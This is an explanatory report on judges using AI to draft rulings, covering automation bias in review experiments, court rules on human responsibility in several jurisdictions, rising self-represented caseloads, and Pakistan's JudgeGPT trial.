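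The unaided students did surprisingly well, catching about three-quarters of the defects that should have blocked judgment, whereas the court had caught none of its six. The students had up to ten minutes and a checklist, which the court doesn't use as standard. They were also more willing to reject cases, and turned away 18% of those that had no such defect. Even so, the gap between the court and the unaided students is larger than the gap between students with and without AI, which suggests that a printed checklist and two more minutes might improve the court's review considerably without AI.

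Some students relied on the tool too much. For nearly every requirement, they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that students without the tool had answered correctly. Students who used the tool caught most of its mistakes, but they must also have overruled a fair number of its correct answers, because the tool alone was right about 93% of the time, averaged over the seven requirements, and they scored only a point higher. Their reported confidence hardly changed.

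The researchers also checked the tool for bias by changing defendants' names to suggest a different race or sex. Its accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. But the task involved dates and sums, so the result is little evidence of whether the tool would be biased in rulings that depend on whom to believe.

Court attorneys might use the tool better than the students did, because they have reviewed hundreds of these files and know where companies go wrong, or worse, because they have less than half the time the students were allowed and no researcher in the building. The students worked with it for only one session, which is too short for anyone to grow complacent. The tool ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes. That would help the cardholder directly, but a reviewer who hasn't seen an error for weeks may stop looking for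 them.

The tool also wrote no rulings. It showed the student one narrow question at a time and placed the evidence beside its answer, so the student could check the answer by comparing a sentence with a highlighted page. A draft judgment would combine all seven answers into a few confidently worded paragraphs, and the reader would have to separate them before checking any. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court, where they could see whether attorneys still open the cited pages after several hundred correct recommendations.

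## What the rules on human responsibility require

Nearly all rules on AI in courts require a human to answer for the ruling. They differ in what the judge must do before signing and in whether anyone could later show that she hadn't done it. If the Los Angeles attorneys stopped opening the cited pages after several hundred correct recommendations, most of the rules would give the cardholder no clear way to prove it.

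### Five things a rule can ask for

A rule can keep the judge responsible, forbid AI from deciding cases, require the judge to verify the output, require the court to disclose that it used AI, or require the court to keep a record. Most texts combine several of these.

The most common clause keeps the judge responsible. Under the Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), published for comment in June, accountability for a decision made with AI "shall rest exclusively upon such officer". The officer can't excuse a plainly wrong decision by blaming a hallucination or a system that nobody can explain. The clause establishes who is responsible for a mistake once it is found. It doesn't require the judge to look for mistakes, though fear of blame may persuade her to.

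The same draft provides that no judicial outcome "shall be reached through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone". A judge who signs an AI-drafted ruling after ten seconds could argue that the algorithm did not decide alone, because she signed the ruling. The draft partly addresses this argument by requiring "independent judicial evaluation" of any AI output on a question of adjudication or sentencing, but it doesn't define that phrase.

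Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) oversees the administration of the country's courts. Its *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) bars judges from using generative AI to decide cases without, in translation, "due guidance, interpretation, verification and review" by the judge. Under this wording, a judge who signs an AI draft without reading it breaks the rule even if the draft is correct.

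Under the Indian draft, courts must "ensure that the parties are informed in a timely and accessible manner" if an AI tool materially assists with a case. The Brazilian resolution requires "automatic registration in the court's internal system" whenever generative AI helps to write a ruling, so that the court can produce statistics, monitor use and carry out audits.

A judge who signs AI drafts without ever reading them could still comply with most of these clauses. She can accept responsibility for the rulings, tell the parties about the AI and let the system log her use of it. Signing an unread draft is itself a breach only if the rules require her to verify it, or if they ban machine decisions and courts read that ban strictly.

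### Whether a draft ruling is "preparatory" under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on systems it classes as high-risk. Point 8(a) of Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, covers AI for courts. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes these as systems that assist judges "in researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying the law to particular facts. The legislators were worried about "potential biases, errors and opacity", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 61*. Under the recital, AI may support judges, but the final decision must remain a human activity. A recital helps courts interpret the Act but doesn't impose a duty by itself.

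Courts may use high-risk systems if they and their suppliers meet requirements on matters such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements do not apply yet, because an amending regulation that the EU published on 24 July 2026 postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). For the uses in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027 (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*).

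Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it performs "a preparatory task to an assessment" or improves "the result of a previously completed human activity" (reproduced in part in *Article 6 classification rules for high risk AI systems*). The supplier makes the initial judgement that a system is exempt and must document it before putting the system on the market.

The exemption for preparatory tasks is meant for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A supplier could fairly argue that a draft ruling is preparatory, since it comes before the judge's assessment, has no legal force until she signs it, and can be thrown away. But unlike sorting the papers in a file, drafting a ruling involves proposing an answer to every question the judge has to assess, and if she signs the draft unchanged,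 it becomes the judgment word for word.

The European Commission also rejects the supplier's case. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026, and *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, from its help desk for the Act, gives detailed examples for courts. The table lists the examples closest to drafting.

| What the AI system does | How the Commission classes it |
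|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or part of one, including the reasons | High-risk |
| Drafts small-claims decisions or undisputed payment orders from templates | High-risk, with no exemption |
| Picks out the relevant law and suggests how it applies to the facts | High-risk, with no exemption |
| Sorts new claims by type | Exempt, unless it also makes substantive recommendations on admissibility |
| Corrects the style of a ruling that a judge wrote | Exempt |
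| Compares a judge's own draft with the file and lists factual questions it missed | Exempt, if it doesn't suggest answers |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence or finds passages in it | Outside point 8(a) |

The entry on small claims matters most for overloaded courts. The Commission refuses an exemption even for simple, undisputed debts because of the system's "proximity to the decision-making and impact on the decision". It also refuses to let suppliers split a product into harmless-looking parts. If one tool sorts facts, finds similar cases and proposes text for the ruling, the Commission classifies the whole tool, even though sorting the facts alone could qualify as preparatory.

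Using AI to write up a decision the judge has already made, as Rodriguez sometimes does, would probably also count as high-risk. The Commission expressly counts drafting the reasons as high-risk. Judges might argue that the AI only improves their decision, but the Commission's example of improvement is proofreading that leaves the content unchanged.

The Commission's classification works less well for a case like the cardholder's, because it depends on how much the software appears to reason, which is a rough guide to how much harm it can do. A tool that puts the dates in her file in order falls outside point 8(a), while one that adds that the company sued too late would almost certainly fall within it. But the date decides her case, so a timeline that leaves out the scanned statement can hurt her as much as a bad draft ruling.

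Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines AI systems* points out that tools lawyers use for their clients fall outside the judicial category because the lawyers don't act for a court. This leaves another gap. If prosecutors in the EU used AI to write findings that judges then copied, as the Harris County judges copied theirs, the drafting tool might fall outside this part of the Act, even though the ruling would be just as machine-written.

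Cuatrecasas also notes that the guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice of the European Union could draw these distinctions differently. But it would be surprising if the Court treated drafting a complete ruling as a preparatory task.

### Oversight and automation bias in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. She must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", a problem that few other laws mention.

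Requiring awareness is a modest demand, however, because a judge who knows about automation bias can still miss a wrong date on page 40. Article 14 mainly concerns what the software makes possible. A drafting tool with a large "reject" button and links to every source would satisfy much of it, even if nobody in the court had time to use either feature.

Under Article 26, the court itself must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list doesn't include time, though a litigant might argue that four minutes for 55 pages is inadequate support, which is a reasonable but not obvious reading.

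The legislators set a firmer minimum for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, and an outsider could check whether they had done so. There is no such requirement for judgments.

The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and requires their users to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A log will show whether the judge opened the bank statement only if the supplier chose to have the system record that. Six months may also be too short for a defendant who first hears of a judgment when her employer starts deducting money from her wages.

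### The credit score that counted as a decision

Long before those duties apply, another EU rule might cover a court that signs nearly every draft. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. A human signature would seem to put a ruling outside Article 22, but in December 2023 the Court of Justice took a less formal view of a similar argument.

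The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and said it merely supplied scores to lenders, who made the decisions.

The Court held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant could then demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would not have had to explain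 it to her.

The same reasoning can be applied to a court where an AI system proposes an outcome, a judge adopts it almost every time, and the court insists that the judge decides. If the final human step did not protect SCHUFA, it is hard to see why a signature should always protect a court. This reasoning would require looking at how the judges actually use the drafts.

A high acceptance rate would not prove that a judge relies strongly on the drafts, since a judge who works out each answer from the file may still agree with nearly all of them. But "draws strongly" probably covers more than rubber-stamping. A lender can think carefully about how far to trust credit scores and still base most refusals on them. Similarly, a judge who catches half the wrong drafts is not rubber-stamping, but she may still be drawing strongly on the drafts.

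Several things limit the judgment's use against courts:

- The Court ruled on a score that predicted how a person would behave, which a lender used in deciding about a contract. A draft ruling on whether a debt is too old makes no such prediction.
- Article 22 allows automated decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, so a legislature could authorise AI drafts.
- Criminal prosecutions largely come under a separate directive, with its own provision on automated decisions.
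- Data protection authorities have no power to supervise courts when they act judicially. A litigant would have to persuade a court to apply the rule to itself or to another court.

The gap in legal protection is also smaller here. A losing party normally receives a judge's reasons and can appeal, which the loan applicant in the SCHUFA case could not do. These protections work well for someone with a lawyer, but for a defendant who never responded and gets a judgment with a sum of money on it, they are not much better than what SCHUFA offered.

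### Brazil's records and Spain's voluntary drafts

The Brazilian resolution comes closest to requiring a record of how a ruling was written. A court must log the use of generative AI in writing a ruling, but the judge may choose whether to mention it in the ruling itself. Before using a high-risk system, a court must also arrange to record the "degree of human supervision" that contributed to the results. If the court recorded that degree honestly and in detail, rather than just ticking a box marked "reviewed by judge", an auditor could see which judges had stopped supervising.

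The CNJ lets the bar association, prosecutors and public defenders see audit and monitoring reports, as appropriate. Electronic case systems must also list the AI models in use, with their versions, on their main screen. This gives a litigant part of what she would need to object to an AI drafter, as German litigants once objected to Jena or Halle. But she may never learn that her own ruling began as an AI draft. The resolution requires courts to tell outside users clearly about AI in the services they receive, but it lets the judge who signs a ruling decide whether to disclose AI use in its text.

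The resolution also prohibits systems that make the user absolutely dependent on a proposed result, with no way to change or review it. Judges must therefore be able to override the software. Only the duty to verify and review addresses the case of a judge who can override it but never does.

Brazilian judges may subscribe to commercial AI tools on their own if their court doesn't provide one made for the judiciary. They need training first, must keep sealed material out of these tools unless they protect it properly, and may not use them for high-risk purposes. They must also report their use to the court. An auditor would therefore have to rely on what the judge reported, at least for work that never passed through the court's own system.

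Spain has a rule specifically for draft rulings. Article 57 of Royal Decree-Law 6/2023 covers "assisted" acts, in which the justice system's software generates all or part of a draft that may support a judicial decision. The software may produce a draft only if the user wants one, and the user must be able to change all of it. The draft is not a ruling until the competent judge validates the final text on her own responsibility.

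The requirement that the user ask for the draft is useful because it lets a judge read the file and form a view before seeing any proposed outcome, which is the order that the experiments on early advice favour. The rule doesn't require that order, though, and a judge who requests every draft before reading the file still complies. A breach would be easy to prove if the software generated drafts unasked or locked part of the text, but if a judge validated a draft without reading it, the file would show only a valid signature.

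### India's permission not to verify

India's draft is more detailed than most, but it contradicts itself on verification. Regulation 8 makes AI output advisory and requires reasonable care to verify its accuracy before anyone uses it. But it also allows the responsible officer to waive verification if the officer records the reasons in writing.

The waiver probably doesn't apply to rulings. Regulation 20 forbids AI to adjudicate without a "Human-in-the-Loop", which the draft defines to include mandatory human review and verification. No authority may relax that prohibition. A judge under pressure could still cite the plain words of Regulation 8. The Supreme Court of India could remove the doubt by limiting the waiver to administrative work.

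The waiver's one merit is that an officer who uses it has to leave a note, so somebody can count the notes and read the reasons. But when there is no note, the record doesn't show whether the officer verified the output or skipped both the checking and the paperwork.

It is easier to check whether a use was approved. The draft's list of permitted uses includes research, transcription, translation and summaries, but not writing rulings. The list is illustrative, but any use outside it needs prior written approval with reasons. Each court must also keep a register of approved systems and their purposes. If a judge used AI to draft rulings and the register showed approval only for research, that would be good evidence of a breach, and no one would have to prove what she had read.

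Parties are less certain to find out that AI helped draft a ruling. The main duty to inform them covers material help with case management, document analysis or judicial administration, but doesn't mention drafting. A separate clause requires a declaration of any AI use the court initiates in a "court process", a term defined to include drafting. The Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts* reads the main duty as covering material assistance to the judge. On that reading, litigants would not be told about every use.

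A person harmed by a prohibited use may apply for a special remedy from the court that used the system. This remedy covers breaches of Regulation 20 but not a failure to verify under Regulation 8, although other legal remedies remain open. She would therefore do better to argue that the judge made no independent evaluation than that the judge checked carelessly. The draft also requires audits at least once a year, but courts must do them in-house and may not give outside auditors the code or data, so an outside expert could hardly test her suspicion.

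The draft rules do not yet bind any Indian court. Comments were due by 15 July 2026, and each chief justice decides when the rules take effect in the courts concerned. The draft also leans towards adopting AI, with a presumption in favour of responsible use and a regulation headed "Innovation over Restraint".

### Principles from other courts

In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judgment about whether a child with autism had to pay towards his treatment. The judge had asked ChatGPT questions and included its answers in the judgment. The Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached his decision before he consulted the chatbot. It held that AI must not replace a judge's reasoning, stressed transparency and verification, and told the body that administers the judiciary to prepare guidance.

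The order of events therefore matters in Colombian law, and the court could assess it partly because the judge had been open about using AI. Someone challenging a less open judge would need a timestamped record of the chatbot exchange, as well as evidence of when the judge made up his mind, which in many cases won't exist.

Pakistan's Supreme Court took a similar position in April 2025, in *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*. It welcomed AI as a help to overburdened courts, insisted that AI must not replace human judgement, and called for guidelines. The judgment gives later courts a principle to cite but no procedure for judges to follow when reviewing a draft, so a complaint would need something close to proof that AI had decided the case.

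In July 2025, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts circulated more practical interim guidance to federal courts. The guidance allows courts to use and test AI, advises against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, and tells users to verify the output. It leaves detailed policies to individual courts and asks them to consider disclosure. A false citation in an order would suggest that nobody verified it, but a false date of last payment would look like an ordinary error unless someone compared it with the file.

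Under guidance from the senior judiciary, judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for what they issue in their names and should check AI output before relying on it. If they use AI in line with the guidance, they generally do not have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. This is oddly inconsistent with the English rule on private advice to magistrates, since similar help from a chatbot can stay private.

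UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, issued guidelines for courts and tribunals in December 2025. It recommends human oversight, transparency and accountability, and governments and courts can use the guidelines to write rules. A litigant can't enforce the guidelines unless a national court or legislature adopts them, so without adoption, proof that a judge ignored them would not establish a breach of law.

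### Do any of them set a minimum of review?

Critics often complain that such texts say who is to blame but not how much the judge must check. The table shows whether this is true of each text.

| Text | What must happen to a draft | What could show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | A competent person must be able to oversee and override it | Missing logs, untrained staff or software that hides its sources |
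| Brazil, CNJ | The judge must verify and review it | Usage logs and supervision records, compared with the case file |
| Spain, Royal Decree-Law 6/2023 | The judge must validate the final text | Drafts generated unasked, locked text or no validation |
| Colombia, T-323 of 2024 | AI must not replace the judge's reasoning | Saved prompts and a record that the judge decided afterwards |
| India, Supreme Court of India draft | The judge must evaluate it independently | No approval in the register, or errors that evaluation would have exposed |
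| Pakistan, 2025 judgment | AI must not replace human judgement | Proof that the judge adopted the output without judging the case |
| US federal interim guidance | The user should verify it | False citations, or a breach of the court's own policy |
| England and Wales guidance | The judge should check it for accuracy | False citations or facts that the file contradicts |
| UNESCO guidelines | A human should oversee it | None that establishes a breach of law, unless a state adopts them |

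The rules in Brazil and India call for review, and the American and English guidance recommends it, so a judge who signs drafts without reading them does not meet those standards. But none of these texts specifies how much review is enough. They don't require the judge to open the sources behind the decisive facts, record which ones she checked, or catch any particular share of wrong drafts. A judge who spends 30 seconds on a draft has reviewed it in some sense, and the losing party generally has to find a mistake before it can show that the review was inadequate.

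There are decent reasons not to specify how much a judge must read. A contested inheritance needs more reading than an unpaid credit card bill, so a fixed number of minutes would be too many for some files and too few for others. A clock like Utah's also wouldn't show whether the judge was reading. And rules that monitored every step of a judge's thinking could threaten her independence, which is the concern behind Justice Frankfurter's bar on questioning the decision-maker.

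Those reasons count against a single number for all cases, but they don't justify letting a judge leave no record of which decisive facts she checked. In the cardholder's case, a useful record could be one line giving the date of the last payment and the page where the judge found it.

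## How courts with heavy caseloads use AI drafts

If writing down one date and one page number takes a minute, doing it for the 30,000 default judgment requests that the Los Angeles court can receive in a year would take 500 hours. A court with a steady caseload could probably find the time, but some courts are getting many more cases than they used to, probably in part because of AI.

### More lawsuits from people without lawyers

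Americans can sue in federal court without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share of civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding cases brought by prisoners, stayed at about 11% from fiscal year 2005 to 2022. It reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025, and the number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, reports a similar rise in the share of plaintiffs without lawyers, from 11.33% to 16.94%.

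Nearly all of the growth in self-represented cases comes from plaintiffs. Self-represented plaintiffs brought about 19,700 cases a year between 2015 and 2022 and 39,167 in 2025, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. The growth is concentrated in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the early work is telling a story clearly in the right format. It is almost absent from patent and securities cases, which need experts and long preparation. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

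One would expect this pattern if chatbots had made complaints easier to write, but Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that chatbots caused it. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there was no group without it for comparison. They also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, and 18% of those from early 2026. Lawyers, journalists and researchers contribute most of the documents in the archive that supplied the complaints, so the test shows that AI text is reaching the courts but not how much of it comes from people without lawyers.

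The cases also involve more paperwork. Self-represented cases filed in spring 2025 averaged 23.3 docket entries (such as motions, responses and orders) in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Entries per case also rose when both sides had lawyers, by 23%. Because the number of self-represented cases grew too, their total early entries per court rose 158%. Yet the courts closed these cases about as quickly as they had before the pandemic. Judges and staff must have worked longer, become more efficient or given each document less attention, and the records don't show which.

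AI saves the plaintiff's time but not the judge's. Federal judges have to read self-represented filings generously, looking for a valid claim even in a badly argued complaint. Only Congress can add permanent district judges. If a complaint that once took two weeks to write now takes an evening, but ruling on it still takes two hours, the easiest way for a judge to keep up is to spend less time on each ruling.

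Shah and Levy propose letting federal judges use AI, sending more simple cases to magistrate judges, or even creating a lower court "that triages the simplest cases mostly with AI". The interim guidance advises against delegating core judicial functions, but they describe current guidance more strictly, as forbidding federal judges to draft opinions with AI. Rodriguez already drafts some rulings with AI. Shah and Levy also expect more pressure on state courts, which handle over 90% of American cases, but they haven't yet measured it.

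Self-represented cases are growing fastest, and they are also cases in which a judge can easily rubber-stamp a draft. Judges dismissed about 63% of the recent ones that ended within 180 days, and the self-represented side clearly won fewer than 1%. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites an earlier study in which self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time. An AI system that proposed dismissing every case would look fairly accurate, and a judge who signed every proposal would seldom hear of a mistake. The Louisiana judges who stopped reading prisoners' petitions relied on similar odds, and one of the petitioners, Nathan Brown, stayed in prison.

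### Pakistan gives judges a chatbot

The largest test of AI in an overloaded court system was in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. The participating judges decided an average of about 115 cases a month. They spent about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments, or roughly 37 minutes a case.

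Mehmood and colleagues worked with the country's judicial academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the system searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes for matching keywords and gives the model the ten best passages. The answer includes footnotes that the judge can open to read the sources.

They then randomly assigned 1,559 volunteers from 118 district courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, to three groups.

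| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | A general course on technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course |

The groups are so uneven because demand for the tool was high and the academy wanted more judges to get the full package. The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and the lecturers repeatedly warned them about invented citations and told them to check sources.

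The targeted training greatly increased how much judges used the chatbot. Judges assigned to the targeted course sent about 212 more prompts each than the control group, while those who got the chatbot with only the general course sent about 25 more. Fewer users logged in over time, however, falling from 692 of 1,326 registered users in March 2025 to 234 of 1,531 in May 2026. Some may have moved to newer commercial chatbots, which the platform's records wouldn't show.

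### Did the judges close more cases?

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district with the median exposure to the programme closed 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with none, an increase of 6.3% over the average district. This estimate does not compare the three groups of judges, because Pakistan publishes case statistics by district, not by judge. The latest figures also covered 2024, before the general-training and control groups started in February 2025.

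The researchers therefore compared districts by the share of their judges who were among the 487 given JudgeGPT and the targeted course in March 2024. The median share was about a fifth. Districts with a higher share closed more cases in 2024, after adjusting for each district's usual level, nationwide changes and the number of judges.

Random assignment makes comparisons between districts less reliable than comparisons between individual judges, because it decided which package each volunteer got but not how many judges in each district volunteered. A district with many volunteers might have been getting faster anyway, perhaps because it had an energetic senior judge. However, the more exposed districts did not look different beforehand on the measures the researchers checked, and the result held when they left out one region at a time.

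The official figures also change sharply from year to year. Pakistan's courts closed 1.8 million cases in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and nearly 5 million in 2024. When the national total rises by half in a year, a busy city court can gain thousands more cases than a rural one for reasons unrelated to AI, which makes a 6% effect hard to isolate. An alternative calculation that handled district size differently also gave a positive result, though a less certain one. The paper's summary table also gives the share of trained judges an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, but a share cannot exceed 1. That may be only a labelling mistake, but the 6.3% estimate depends on this variable.

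The estimate looks too large when it is divided among the judges who had the tool. If a fifth of the judges raised a district's output by 6.3% and their colleagues worked as before, each trained judge closed about 32% more cases, or around 450 extra cases a year in a district of average size. But judges in the targeted group sent only a little over 200 prompts each in the first 40 weeks, so every prompt would have had to produce about two extra closed cases. This could happen if a judge used one answer as a template for dozens of similar orders, or shared it with colleagues. It seems more likely that the true effect is smaller, or that something else also sped up these districts.

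Judges with JudgeGPT did not report spending more time on legal research or administration. If they did close a third more cases in the same hours, their time per case would have fallen from 37 minutes to about 28. Mehmood and colleagues reasonably call this higher productivity. But it matters a great deal to the losing party whether the judge saved those nine minutes by typing less or by reading less, and neither the survey nor the court statistics show which.

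JudgeGPT cost $2.73 per registered user per month to run, not counting staff. The researchers estimate that each dollar spent on it saved the courts about $38.50, because closing the same number of cases without it would have meant paying more judges. Under more cautious assumptions, they still estimate savings of more than $10 per dollar. All these estimates count a closed case the same whether the ruling was right or wrong.

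### What judges asked it to do

The platform kept the judges' chats, so the researchers could see whether judges wanted help with the wording or with the decision. They call the more worrying kind of request "substantive AI delegation", in which the judge "hands off a high-agency task". She asks the AI to decide the outcome, produce the reasoning or write the ruling, and gives it little beyond the facts.

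In about a fifth of prompts, judges asked the AI how a case should be decided. One asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. Another described a dispute between two brothers over the family business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information about law or procedure. In roughly another fifth, the judge appeared to have already decided the matter and wanted the AI to write or edit the text.

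These figures come from a language model that sorted the chats using only the judges' prompts, which don't show what a judge was thinking when she wrote them. The prompt in the bail case could have come from a judge who had read the file and reached a view before asking JudgeGPT as a test, which is the sequence that the experiments on early advice favour, or from one who copied the answer into her order.

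The sorting may also understate how much of the reasoning judges handed over. The instructions to the model give "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order." as an example of a request where the judge has done all the intellectual work. But an acquittal usually needs reasons, such as why the judge disbelieved a witness. If the judge supplies only the verdict, the AI has to come up with those reasons.

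Targeted training changed what judges used JudgeGPT for. Compared with judges who had taken only the general course, trained judges used it more to improve their own text and for summaries. They asked fewer open legal questions, which the lecturers had warned were especially likely to produce invented answers. Mehmood and colleagues also report a shift towards requests in which the judge had already made the decision. They don't say whether trained judges delegated decisions to the AI less often, or by how much.

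Users sent about 378,000 prompts between March 2024 and May 2026. If users delegated substantive work in a fifth of them, they made about 75,000 such requests. The number of affected rulings is probably much lower, because some of the prompts came from test accounts and court secretaries, and one case may account for several prompts. Nobody has reported how many of the answers ended up in a signed ruling.

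### What appeals and AI scores show about quality

The case for JudgeGPT depends on the extra rulings being as good as the old ones. To check this, Mehmood and colleagues first looked at appeals. On average, parties filed about 19 appeals for every 1,000 closed cases. In districts where a fifth of the judges had taken part, the rate was lower by about 0.15 per 1,000, or one fewer appeal in nearly 7,000 cases. The researchers treat this decline as only suggestive because it does not hold up under their strictest statistical checks. It is better evidence that appeals did not rise sharply.

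A wave of obviously careless rulings would probably have made many litigants complain, but a smaller problem would not show up in appeals. Suppose AI led the judges who used it to get one extra ruling in a hundred wrong, and one in twenty of the people harmed appealed. In a district where a fifth of the judges had the tool, this would add one appeal per 10,000 closed cases, too few for the study to detect reliably.

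The appeal figures cover only 2024, so they would miss later appeals against rulings from the end of that year. They count appeals to other judges in the same district courts, not to the High Courts, and don't show how many succeeded. That information may take years to become available. A fluent ruling could also lower the appeal rate by convincing the losing party that the judge had considered their argument when the judge had not.

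The other evidence comes from about 4,000 opinions that judges submitted as part of the courses. The researchers used an OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, to compare opinions the same judge had written before and after the experiment began, without indicating which was which. The model chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group. This analysis covered 259 judges, and the difference is only weakly significant.

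To check the model's preferences against human judgment, the researchers had two experienced Pakistani lawyers compare 90 of the pairs. Leaving out ties, the lawyers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the model 70.6% of the time. At least for this task, the model can therefore stand in for one lawyer about as well as another lawyer could.

But the task was to compare two texts for clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. Neither the lawyers nor the model had the case files, so if an opinion stated clearly that the Los Angeles cardholder last paid in 2022, they could not have known that the right year was 2021. The scores can show that AI helped judges write better-looking rulings, which has some value for the people who must read them, but not that the rulings were correct. Readers may also be less likely to check them because they are well written.

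The scores could also favour AI because the GPT model comparing the opinions may have been more likely to choose text that a GPT model helped write. An AI detector found more machine-written text in the later opinions of judges with JudgeGPT. The lawyers' agreement reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, since the lawyers might like the same polished style.

The paper is also inconsistent about judges who got the chatbot without the targeted course. In an ethics appendix, it warns that access alone may make opinions worse, but its main results show a higher quality score for those judges, with a very wide margin of error. Either way, the paper is not good evidence that training protects the quality of rulings. The experiment does show that training led judges to use the tool more, and for somewhat safer tasks.

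### When the draft arrives in other courts

In Shenzhen, the AI drafts the ruling after the judge has chosen the outcome, so it can't suggest who should win. Counting the judge's edits would show how much of the draft she rewrote, but not whether she reconsidered the outcome.

In the United States, judges receive the AI draft at different stages. Rodriguez decides first, but the order is unclear in the Learned Hand pilot in Los Angeles, where the AI helps with tentative rulings. One advantage of trying AI on tentative rulings is that California courts often show them to the parties before a hearing. A lawyer can then point out a wrong date before the judge signs anything, though this doesn't help a cardholder who never responds.

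It is hard to say how common this is among American judges. A survey of AI use in the federal courts drew answers from 112 judges. Even if they were a random sample, a percentage based on all 112 could be off by about nine points in either direction. The judges who responded may also be unusually keen on AI or unusually worried about it. A judge's own account of how carefully she checks AI output is weak evidence, since few judges would describe themselves as careless.

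Brazil has a very large backlog of cases and about eight judges per 100,000 people, more than Pakistan but far fewer than the European average. Its courts have built their own drafting tools. National rules require judges to review the tools' output and courts to log that AI helped. A court that also kept the first draft could compare it with the signed ruling and publish how often judges changed the outcome, the facts or only the wording, which a simple log of AI use can't show.

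Automation can also save courts time without drafting rulings. In a test in Fortaleza, Brazil, court clerks who had help from automation processed 37.6% more files a day. Mistakes in that work can still hurt people, for instance if a document ends up in the wrong file, but the automation doesn't raise doubts about whether the judge really made the decision. Litigants should get their rulings sooner if files were waiting for clerks, but if files were waiting for the judge, faster clerks will only add to her backlog, and she may then want an AI drafter too.

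Russia has gone further than most countries by setting a numerical target. Under a plan from September 2026, AI is to help produce between 30% and 50% of draft procedural documents by 2030. "Procedural documents" could cover both a notice of a hearing date and a reasoned decision, so it is unclear from the target how many rulings would begin as AI drafts. The target also rewards courts for producing drafts, regardless of quality. A court could reach 50% with drafts that judges discard, but reaching the target and keeping cases moving would both be easier if judges signed them.

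The Indian pilots have kept AI further from the ruling, limiting it to legal research and dictation. A judge who dictates her reasons still has to compose them herself, so she keeps whatever benefit comes from doing so. The software can transcribe her words incorrectly, but she is well placed to notice because she knows what she said. Using AI for research is riskier, because a tool that finds five cases supporting the landlord and misses the one supporting the tenant can influence the result without drafting any of the ruling. India's courts also face heavy caseloads, and their choice shows that an overloaded court can start with uses of AI other than drafting rulings.

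### Who measures the checking

Nearly everywhere, the judge who uses the draft to save time is also supposed to check it. The table compares what is known about that check in each place. A dash means the pilot produces no draft rulings.

| Where | When the draft arrives | Who checks it | Public information on what judges change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, JudgeGPT | Whenever the judge asks, sometimes apparently before she decides | The judge | Prompts and text scores, but no count of changes |
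| Shenzhen | After the judge chooses the outcome | The same judge | No known count |
| Los Angeles, Learned Hand | Unclear | The judge, perhaps with a research attorney | No known count |
| Brazil, court-built tools | Varies | The judge, under the national rules | Logs of use, but no known count of changes |
| Russia, plan for 2030 | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Only a target for output |
| India, pilots | – | – | – |

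The best measurements of how well people review AI output come from the experiment by Worledge and colleagues, but it involved law students and a tool that wrote no rulings. No court seems to have published the share of errors its judges catch in AI-drafted rulings before signing them. Even figures on how often judges accept the drafts are hard to find.

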